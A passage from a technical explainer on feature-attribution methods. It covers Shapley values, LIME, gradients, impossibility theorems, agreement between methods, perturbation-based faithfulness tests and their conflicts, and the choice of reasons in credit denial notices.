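In another of their simulations, only 10 of 20 features affected the output, and the task was to find them from the top 10 scores for each data point. The plain gradient, which is poor at measuring contributions, was nearly perfect at this task when the effects were linear. Methods with a single average baseline often missed important features, because they give a feature a score near zero whenever its value is near the average. Shapley-based methods that average over many baselines avoid much of this problem, and they did best when the effects were nonlinear and there was plenty of training data.

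### Correlated features and sampling noise

Two programs can use the same Shapley formula and the same reference data and still disagree about correlated features. In the two-thermometer example, replacing unknown readings gave scores of 1 and 0, while conditioning on known readings gave ½ and ½. Conditioning requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. Sarpong and Commey describe several ways to get one, such as fitting a multivariate normal distribution or training a generative model, but each adds a second model that could be wrong. They recommend replacement as the default for tree models on tabular data, supplemented by conditioning where the correlation is structural, for example when one column is computed from another.

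Sampling noise is much easier to fix. In the repair bill, the exact Shapley values are 3 for parts and 2 each for hours and workers, because whichever of these two comes later in an order gets the whole labour charge of 4. Suppose a program estimates these values from nine random orders. If hours come later than workers in at least seven of them, their estimated score is at least 28/9, or about 3.1, which puts them above parts. The same can happen to workers, so the program would rank the wrong feature first in about 18% of runs. With 100 orders, this would practically never happen.

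Rerunning a method with a different random seed reveals this kind of noise, and a larger sample reduces it. Similarly, when LIME uses few altered copies, its linear model may fit the peculiarities of those copies. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) notes that LIME's implementations don't seem to test the linear fit on held-out copies.

### Different neighbourhoods of the input

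Han and colleagues wanted a single description that would cover all of these methods. Theirs starts from the idea behind LIME: an explanation is a simple function $g$ that imitates the complicated model $f$ near the input $x_0$. To make this precise, one has to say which points count as near and how to measure the mismatch. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be a distribution of perturbations $\xi$ around the input, $\ell$ a loss that is zero only when $f$ and $g$ match there, and $\mathcal{G}$ the set of simple functions allowed. The explanation is then

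$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

When $\mathcal{G}$ consists of linear functions, eight popular methods fit this template, if we allow the mismatch to leave out a constant offset. They include occlusion, which switches off one feature at a time, and C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds continuous noise to the input.

| Method | Points at which it compares $f$ and $g$ | What it matches |
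|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly close to the input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | A cloud of random noise around the input | Slopes |
| C-LIME | The same cloud | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Input×Gradient | The last stretch of that line, next to the input | Slopes |
| LIME | Copies with features switched off, weighted towards the original | Outputs |
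| KernelSHAP | Copies with features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies that differ by one feature at a time | Outputs |

Some methods don't fit, among them DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, a method for image networks that works from an internal layer.

From the template, Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Define the distance between the model and the simple functions as the smallest worst-case error that any simple function can achieve:

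$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. This is because $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the worst-case error of the best explanation, so every explanation has an error at least that large at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

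For example, suppose we approximate $f(x) = x^2$ between −1 and 1 with a straight line. The line with the smallest maximum error over the whole range is flat at ½, and it misses by ½ in the middle and at both ends. The tangent at $x = 1$ is exact at that point but misses by 4 at $x = -1$. Which line is the better explanation depends on where it should hold.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by testing whether the explanation recovers the model when the model is itself linear. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights $w_i$ and pass. The other five methods return $w_ix_i$ and fail on continuous data. For such data, they recommend the first three, or modified versions of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion remain unreliable there even after modification, because they only try each feature switched on or off. Koenen and Wright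 take almost the opposite view. They regard $w_ix_i$ as the ideal and consider plain gradients unsuitable for local contributions. Neither side has refuted the other, and the choice depends on whether the user wants to predict what the model will do if, say, income rises slightly, which requires $w_i$, or to divide up the present output, which requires $w_ix_i$.

The split also appears in real data. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy from 20 features of a country. The methods formed two clusters with similar scores within each: SmoothGrad and the gradient in one, and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient in the other. One cluster did better in a perturbation test that replaced features with zero, and the other did better when the test added noise to them.

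### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

The no-free-lunch theorem leaves users some comfort, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be far from the input they care about. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, take away some of that comfort for a large group of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Their results concern methods with two properties:

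- Completeness, as for Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline may be a whole distribution instead of a single input. The scores then add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

They also assume that features can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside the interval the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also include any function that behaves in a chosen way inside the interval and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, meet this condition if the chosen behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

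The main proof idea needs only one feature. Suppose a model ignores every feature except number $j$. Completeness and linearity then fix the score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This formula does not depend on whether the function is rising or falling at $x_j$. One can therefore choose any behaviour near the input and still get any score by changing the function further away, which changes the baseline average.

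Suppose an applicant's feature has the value 2 and the baseline is 0. One model outputs $x/2$ everywhere. A second outputs $1.5x$ up to $x = 1$ and $2 - x/2$ after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the applicant's value, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the feature a score of 1 in each model. But raising the feature would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second. The gradient at $x = 2$ shows this difference, since it is +½ in the first model and −½ in the second.

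Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in terms of hypothesis tests. A user looks at the scores and decides between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the guaranteed probability of being right when the first behaviour holds, and sensitivity, in the statistical meaning of the word, is the guaranteed probability when the second holds. For any complete and linear method and any way of reading its scores,

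$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives ½ and ½, which already reaches this limit.

In the construction, every complete and linear method gives the feature the same score, and that score contains no information about what the user wants to know. The result therefore does not imply that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey present it as proof of this.

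The theorem covers the worst case, and a trained network may behave much better than a function built as a counterexample. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by averaging over simple models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ and with suitable baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. With $n = 2$ and a baseline of −0.8 or 0.8 with equal chance, for example, the share is about 31%.

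Their experiments answer the objection more directly. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then raised and lowered individual features by up to 10% of their range to see how the output changed. They tested whether the scores predicted if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

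These results apply to questions about what happens near the input when a feature changes. They don't count against using SHAP to divide up the difference between the model's output and a baseline, which is what its formula does. For questions about changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs and checking the outputs. This is guaranteed to work with enough runs if a limit is known on how fast the output can change. In their example with 10 features, roughly 20,000 runs detect an output change of more than 1% at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

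A later paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Its main result is that a single local explanation gives no definite information about a complex decision function unless someone also guarantees that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. The paper therefore expresses doubt that current local methods could be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act.

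### What agreement is worth

When two methods identify the same feature, their agreement is stronger evidence that both are right if they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose there are ten features and one of them is the true top feature for the question at hand. Each of two methods names it with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Both name the same wrong feature with probability $9 \times (0.4/9)^2 \approx 0.018$. So

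$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.018} \approx 0.95$$

If the two methods share all their errors, they always agree, and the probability that they are right is still 0.6.

Real pairs of methods fall somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to let the second method copy the first in a certain share of cases and work independently in the rest:

| Share of cases copied | How often they agree | Probability right when they agree |
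|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 69% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 |

In this model, the pairs of methods that agree most often are those whose agreement is the weakest evidence that they are right. High agreement between two methods is therefore no reason to trust them unless there is separate reason to think their errors are independent.

Even if two methods err independently, their agreement may not be strong evidence when they tend to pick the same wrong feature. This could happen when a redundant feature closely tracks the true one. Suppose each method errs with probability 0.4 and always picks that same wrong feature when it does. The two then agree on the wrong feature with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$, and the probability of being right when they agree falls to $0.36/0.52$, or 0.69.

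Many popular methods share enough of their construction that one would expect shared errors:

- With less and less noise, SmoothGrad becomes the gradient.
- Input×Gradient and the basic form of LRP give identical scores on ReLU networks. DeepLIFT with its rescale rule and a zero baseline joins them if the network also has no constant terms.
- Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT over several baselines, and GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients in the same way.
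- LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a weighted linear model to copies of the input with features switched off. If the network behaves strangely on such copies, both will be misled.
- C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge on the same scores as the number of samples grows.

The pairs that Krishna and colleagues found to agree closely, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, come from this list. Their agreement mostly confirms that the software works. Agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients would be better evidence, because LIME needs only the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, while Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients along a line from a baseline to the input. But the two methods can still share a badly chosen baseline.

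### Averaging and training for agreement

Averaging works when the explanations are noisy estimates of one quantity. If two runs of KernelSHAP have independent errors, their average has half the variance of either. Averaging can also make sense when the baselines differ. In the repair bill example, the Shapley values were (3, 2, 2) with a baseline of zero and (3, 2, 0) with the minimum call-out as the baseline. Their average, (3, 2, 1), is the exact Shapley explanation when the baseline is picked at random from the two with equal probability.

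An average of different kinds of score has no such meaning. The gradient for the same bill was (3, 2, 4), and its average with the first set of Shapley values is (3, 2, 3). These numbers sum to 8, but the bill is 7, and the 3 for workers isn't the effect of adding a worker, which is 4.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead of the explanations. During training, they penalised the network for differences between two methods' attributions as well as for wrong predictions. On three datasets, this increased agreement on new data, even between methods outside the penalty, but there was a trade-off with accuracy. The trade-off may be worthwhile if the new function is simpler and easier to explain. However, this produces a different model, so its explanations can't settle what the original one was doing. Agreement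 between the methods also stops being a useful check, because the model was trained to produce it.

### Agreement across models

Researchers also compare explanations from several models trained for the same task, usually with one attribution method, to test whether a finding depends on one fitted model. They can change the random seed to test the effect of chance in training, the data fold to test the effect of the particular sample, or the type of model to test the effect of its form. Two models may get different explanations that are both faithful, because the models may rely on different features, as when one forecast relies on thermometer A and another on thermometer B.

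Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, turned this kind of comparison into a method. They consider all models of a given type that perform well enough and keep only the statements about feature importance that hold in every one of them. The result is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of features have no ranking. Suppose three equally accurate credit models give these scores:

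| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Debt | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Age | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Income ranks above debt and age in every model, so the partial order includes both rankings. Debt and age change places in the second model, so the partial order leaves them unranked, although an average would put debt clearly ahead. Checking every good model is feasible only for certain types, and Laberge and colleagues worked with additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For a deep network, analysts can train a handful of alternatives, but they may miss a good model that contradicts the rest.

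Medical researchers now make such comparisons routinely. Bamodu, Nezam and Chung (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, report a "cross-model consensus" for models that classify breast cell samples as benign or malignant. They used SHAP to rank 30 features for each of three tree-based models, and the rank correlations between pairs of models were 0.86, 0.82 and 0.67. The highest-ranked features were the perimeter, area and number of concave points of the most abnormal cell nuclei.

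This is decent evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one of the three algorithms. But all three models were trained on the same 455 samples and explained with the same method, so a flaw in the samples or the method could affect every ranking. If the samples had included an informative patient ID, as in the medical dataset that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, all three models could have ranked it first. The comparison also left out logistic regression, which had the highest accuracy of the eight models on the test samples. Since the perimeter of a nucleus largely determines its area, the order of those two features probably means little.

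Fatima, Lashari and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting-based Alzheimer’s disease classification on the DARWIN dataset*, did a more demanding check on 174 people who each completed 25 handwriting tasks. They retrained two tree-based models in each of five data folds and computed SHAP values only for people left out of that model's training data. Timing features were prominent overall. The ranks of individual features were less reliable, and they depended partly on an earlier step that kept only 60 or 90 of the 450 features. For every task, total time exactly equalled time on paper plus time in the air, so the models could divide the importance among these three redundant features in many ways. Fatima and colleagues therefore put more weight on families of features that recur than on any single rank.

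They also searched for the best seven tasks separately in each fold. The average overlap between two folds' sets, measured as shared tasks divided by all distinct tasks in the pair, was 0.195. Random sets of seven from 25 tasks would average about 0.17. Only one task appeared in all five sets, even though any two folds shared most of their training data. A researcher who ran the search only once would not have seen that most of the selected tasks change from fold to fold.

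### Reporting the choices

Readers can judge a disagreement only if they know what each analyst computed. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten things to report with any local attribution:

1. The model, its training data and the exact output explained, such as a probability or a raw score.
2. What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display, such as dropping signs.
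3. The baseline or reference data.
4. How the method represents an absent feature, for example by substitution or conditioning.
5. The path, or the way of sampling combinations of features.
6. Which axioms the method satisfies.
7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty.
8. Whether the scores change when someone randomises the model's weights or the training labels.
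9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. Known problems that apply to the case.

Most items on the list take one line. In the example of a credit model, the third entry is 1,000 reference samples from the training data, and the tenth is a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. The breast cancer study shows why the list is useful. Its methods section names the SHAP algorithm for trees but omits the reference data and how absent features were handled, so a reader can't tell which version of the Shapley values the study ranked.

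Sarpong and Commey add a procedure for handling two conflicting explanations. An analyst first confirms that both explain the same output with the same units, such as words or pixels, and then compares their baselines and how they treat absent features. Next, the analyst measures each method's sampling error against a much larger run. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches.

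The checklist is a proposal, and no professional body has to enforce it. An analyst can also fill it in accurately and still have made a poor choice. For example, an analyst who wants to explain global warming since 1850 might report a baseline of zero. This satisfies the third item, but the map will still show mainly that the tropics are warm.

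## Perturbing the input of a fixed model

A perturbation test checks whether an explanation is right about the model by running the same model on altered inputs. This is more direct than comparing explanations with one another, which doesn't establish whether any of them is right. For a credit model, the tester could replace an applicant's income with the average income and record the change in predicted risk. The tester only needs to be able to run the model, without consulting experts or doing any new training.

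*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts eight of the many such tests in one notation. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the class it predicts for $x$. The tester keeps scoring this class even if the model predicts a different one for the altered input. For a set of features $S$, let $x_{\setminus S}$ be the input with the features in $S$ removed, and $x_S$ the input with only those features kept. The tester can delete a word from a sentence, but a pixel or a table column must have some value, so removing it means replacing that value with another.

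### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test works through an attribution from the top:

1. Rank the features by their scores, highest first.
2. Remove the first feature, run the model and record its output.
3. Remove the second feature as well, run the model again, and continue until no features are left.
4. Average the recorded outputs.

With $T_k$ for the top-k features and $d$ for the number of features,

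$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s(x_{\setminus T_k})$$

If the features at the top of the list really drive the prediction, the output should fall early, so a low average is good. The ranking keeps the sign of the scores here, because removing a feature that counts against the class would raise the output. Insertion runs the other way. It starts with everything removed and restores the features from the top, so a high average is good:

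$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s(x_{T_k})$$

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the original deletion test for images set pixels to zero, and the original insertion test restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the image. An older method similar to deletion, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), fills square regions of the image with random values and averages the drop in the model's output.

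All of these use only the order of the features, so changing the top score from 5 to 500 would leave the results the same.

The repair bill from earlier, $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ for one part, two hours and one worker, shows how the tests can differ. The gradient ranked workers first, then parts, then hours. Shapley values with a zero baseline ranked parts first and the other two equal, so we place hours second to break the tie.

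| Order | Bill as features go | Deletion (low is good) | Bill as features return | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, parts, hours | 3, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0, 3, 7 | 3.3 |
| Parts, hours, workers | 4, 0, 0 | 1.3 | 3, 3, 7 | 4.3 |

The gradient's order scores better on deletion but worse on insertion. Deleting the only worker removes the whole labour charge of 4, so workers are the best feature to delete first. They are a poor feature to insert first because restoring a worker with no hours to work adds nothing.

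The insertion and deletion tests can't conflict like this if the output is a sum of separate feature effects and both tests use the same replacement values. The output with the top k features removed and the output with only those features kept then add up to the same total for every k, so an order that beats another on insertion beats it by the same amount on deletion. The original image versions of the tests used different replacement values, so this result doesn't apply to them.

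### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

The next two tests come from work on language models and judge a selected set of features $R$, which may be the top-k features of an attribution:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

Suppose a model calls the review "a dull film with fine costumes" negative, and the explanation selects "dull". Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score for "negative" when the tester deletes "dull", and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester deletes everything except "dull", and a small drop is good. The name is confusing, since a high sufficiency score means the selected words are insufficient. "ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models", which introduced these tests, also averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, to avoid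 relying on a single cutoff.

Infidelity uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The tester draws a random change $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual drop in the output with the drop that the scores predict:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_i \phi_i I_i - \big[s(x) - s(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

A low value is good. For the repair bill, the gradient is $(3, 2, 4)$. If the tester takes away one hour, the gradient correctly predicts a drop of 2. If the tester takes away one hour and the only worker, it predicts a drop of 6, but the bill falls only from 7 to 3. The error is 2, and its square, 4, goes into the average. The formula multiplies each score by the change in its feature, so it treats the score as a rate per unit. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give totals, so for a fair test the tester has to divide them by each feature's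 distance from the baseline first.

Each test therefore depends on a particular reading of the attribution:

| Test | Reading of the attribution | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The order in which losing features hurts the prediction fastest | Low |
| Insertion | The order in which restoring features rebuilds the prediction fastest | High |
| Comprehensiveness | The prediction depends on these features | High |
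| Sufficiency | These features are enough for the prediction | Low |
| Infidelity | A forecast of how far the output will move | Low |

Robustness scores also come from perturbing the input, but they measure how much the explanation changes. A faithful explanation of a chaotic system may have to change a lot.

### Opposite results from a model with nothing hidden

Take a model with three features and this output:

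$$s = 0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$$

All three inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Removing a feature means setting its value to 0. The first two features are redundant because either one alone supplies the full 0.6.

| Selected features | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 0.4 | 0 |

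When an explanation is limited to one feature, comprehensiveness ranks $x_3$ above $x_1$, because removing $x_3$ lowers the output and removing $x_1$ does not. Sufficiency ranks $x_1$ above $x_3$, because the output is 0.6 with $x_1$ alone and 0.4 with $x_3$ alone. When an explanation has two features, comprehensiveness is highest for the redundant pair, but sufficiency is best for one feature of that pair together with $x_3$.

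Infidelity is a family of tests, because the result depends on which features the tester removes. In the same model, removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.4, while the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the tester only removes single features, the scores $(0, 0, 0.4)$ have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.06. If the tester always removes all three features at once, the output falls by 1, so the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the scores $(0, 0, 0.4)$ have an infidelity of 0.36.

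Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which three tests each choose a different winner. Their model has four features and an output of 20. They score three attributions by infidelity (removing one feature at a time) and by the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the top two features:

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
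| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution matches every single-feature drop exactly but ranks last on both of the other tests. The function is fairly ordinary, since switching a feature on never lowers its output.

These examples have no random error or unfamiliar inputs, and the whole function is known, so more careful measurement could not make the tests agree.

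### Off-distribution inputs and the replacement value

Tests on real networks have two further problems. Removing pixels can create off-distribution inputs, so a fall in the output doesn't necessarily mean that evidence was lost. The tester must also choose what replaces the missing pixels, and different replacements can favor different attribution methods.

The choice of replacement can change which feature an attribution should rank first. For example, in the linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point $(1, 5)$, replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output by 3 and replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ should come first. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the average change is 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ should come first. The first test rewards methods that score a feature by $w_ix_i$, its weight times its value, while the second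 rewards methods that score it by the weight $w_i$ alone. Han and colleagues found the same split in their life-expectancy data.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for deletion. With zero replacement, the best methods for any linear model are Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the model's outputs over randomly masked images. With added noise, they say the best are the gradient and SmoothGrad. The second proof gets the order backwards. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the order that minimises the deletion score runs from the smallest weight to the largest. The main point still holds, because with added noise the order depends only on the weights and no longer on the feature values.

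Their experiments covered the image classifier ResNet50, about a dozen attribution methods, and 14,000 explanations. They tried 11 replacements of four kinds:

- noise
- a single value, such as zero, the mean or the median
- something local, such as the average of nearby pixels or a shuffled patch
- a version of the image that keeps only part of its frequency content

Under deletion, the ranking of the attribution methods changed a great deal from one replacement to another. A researcher could therefore search for a replacement that favours a particular method.

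The rankings under insertion were much more stable. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of replacement pixels, so methods score well mostly by quickly restoring something the network can recognise. Similar methods have that advantage whichever replacement is used, which would explain the stable rankings without making them right. When the network was a vision transformer instead, insertion was slightly unstable too, and deletion was as unreliable as before.

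An earlier proposal was to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, in the hope that the effect of the replacement would cancel out. Picard and colleagues tested this with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the replacement.

A good replacement should remove information while keeping the image similar to the network's training data. None of the 11 replacements did both well, and those that removed more information generally produced images less like the training data. Filling the gap with a generative model produces more natural images but can restore the information the test was meant to remove. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the tester removes the snow, the generative model will probably fill the gap with more snow. The network's output then hardly changes, and an attribution that correctly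 identified the snow gets a bad score.

Picard and colleagues construct a replacement image for each network. They start with the average frequency strengths of the dataset's photographs, which makes the image somewhat natural, and adjust the rest until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that only the last layer's constant terms determine the output. The tester takes the replacement pixels for every photograph from this one image. This method removed information with less distortion than existing replacements. The images differed greatly between networks, so a patch that looks empty to a person, or carries no information for one network, may carry information for another network.

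This is a sensible improvement, but a better trade-off doesn't prove the resulting rankings are correct, since nobody knows the correct ranking for ResNet50. The optimisation may also miss the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. For now, an easy precaution is to run the test with several replacements and report only the comparisons that give the same result with all of them. ROAR, covered in the next section, instead retrains the network on the altered images.

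### Disagreement in practice and usefulness to people

Tests also conflict on ordinary data. Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), who applied reliability checks from psychometrics to tests for image explanations and found that the tests don't measure the same notion of fidelity. They also cite Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), who worked with tabular data and documented disagreement between faithfulness metrics. A developer can therefore call a method "more faithful" based on one test when another test gives the opposite result.

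A separate question is whether a good score means that an explanation will help anyone. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to find out. Participants saw five images with the model's prediction for each, and most also saw a map from one attribution method. They then had to predict what the model would say about seven new images, this time without any maps. Each participant completed three such rounds. The measure of usefulness after seeing K training images was

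$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without them}}$$

Colin and colleagues combined the results of the three rounds into one number, where 1 means that the explanations made no difference. They also gave one group maps, unrelated to the model, that marked visually striking regions, in case any map would make people pay more attention.

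In the first of three tasks, a model had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, the model separated two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to distinguish. In the third, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the examples were errors.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
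| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over no explanation. In the last round with the huskies, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the model's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without explanations. No method improved people's predictions for the foxes.

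Across the three tasks, the relation between a method's deletion score and its usefulness was weak and possibly negative. Some of the least useful methods for the huskies and leaves had among the best deletion scores. A deletion score is therefore a poor substitute for testing with users.

The result is weaker evidence that deletion fails to measure faithfulness. The comparison covers only six methods in three tasks, and in one of those tasks none of the methods helped, so there was no usefulness to predict. An explanation can also be accurate without being helpful. A map may correctly show that the model relies on a fox's ears, but a viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears leads the model to classify the animal as a kit fox. Colin and colleagues found evidence that supports this, since the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

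### Choosing a test by its use

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the conflicts between tests come mainly from choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open. They describe any test in their family by three such choices:

- Comparison: which altered inputs does the tester compare with the original, and how often does each one occur?
- Assessment: which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour?
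- Aggregation: how does the tester combine the results, for example by an average or a correlation?

In symbols, with $\nu$ for the distribution of comparisons, $\ell$ for the assessment of a comparison $\omega$, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the aggregation, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, with the selected features removed, and assesses it by the drop in the output. AOPC assesses in exactly the same way but averages over many removals of increasing size. The eight tests fall into three groups:

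| Group | What should happen | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores match or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the identified features moves the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The identified features support the output, or disturbing the others leaves it alone | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

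Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features of a fixed size and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of the removed features' scores. The two prediction-gap tests add noise to either the top-k features or all the others, and measure the size of the change in the output, regardless of direction. They therefore differ from comprehensiveness even when applied to the same features. Removing a selected feature that counted against the predicted class would raise the output, which lowers comprehensiveness but increases the prediction gap.

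Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they turn down a credit application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must give the "principal reasons" for the denial, and the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The consumer regulator withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the legal duty remains.

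Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for producing such reasons. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among these factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a particular correspondence test. The tester switches random groups of the applicant's factors to the reference values and measures how strongly the drop in risk correlates with the share of the notice's reasons that were switched. A stronger correlation means a better notice. A bank that adopts the procedure therefore also adopts this test, even if it never intended to measure faithfulness.

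Shanklin and colleagues then examine which of the test's choices the setting can justify, and find good grounds for a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender said no instead of yes, and to help the applicant see what fell short. The regulatory support is only partial. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants. The bank's procedure allows a reference close to the threshold, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

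Joint effects are harder to attribute. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A record of late payments adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice that gives the top two factors as reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

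Applying comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the log-odds gives different results for the same applicant:

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | **4** |
| Short history, late payments | 5 | **7** | 6.5 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The second notice, which also scores higher on comprehensiveness, would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix. But the effect of correcting single factors isn't a good general rule for choosing reasons. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, correcting only one of two bad factors would achieve nothing, and a notice based on single corrections would give neither as a reason. The redundant features in the three-feature model behave this way. Shanklin and colleagues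 conclude that the purposes of the notice are relevant to how joint effects should be treated but don't fully determine it.

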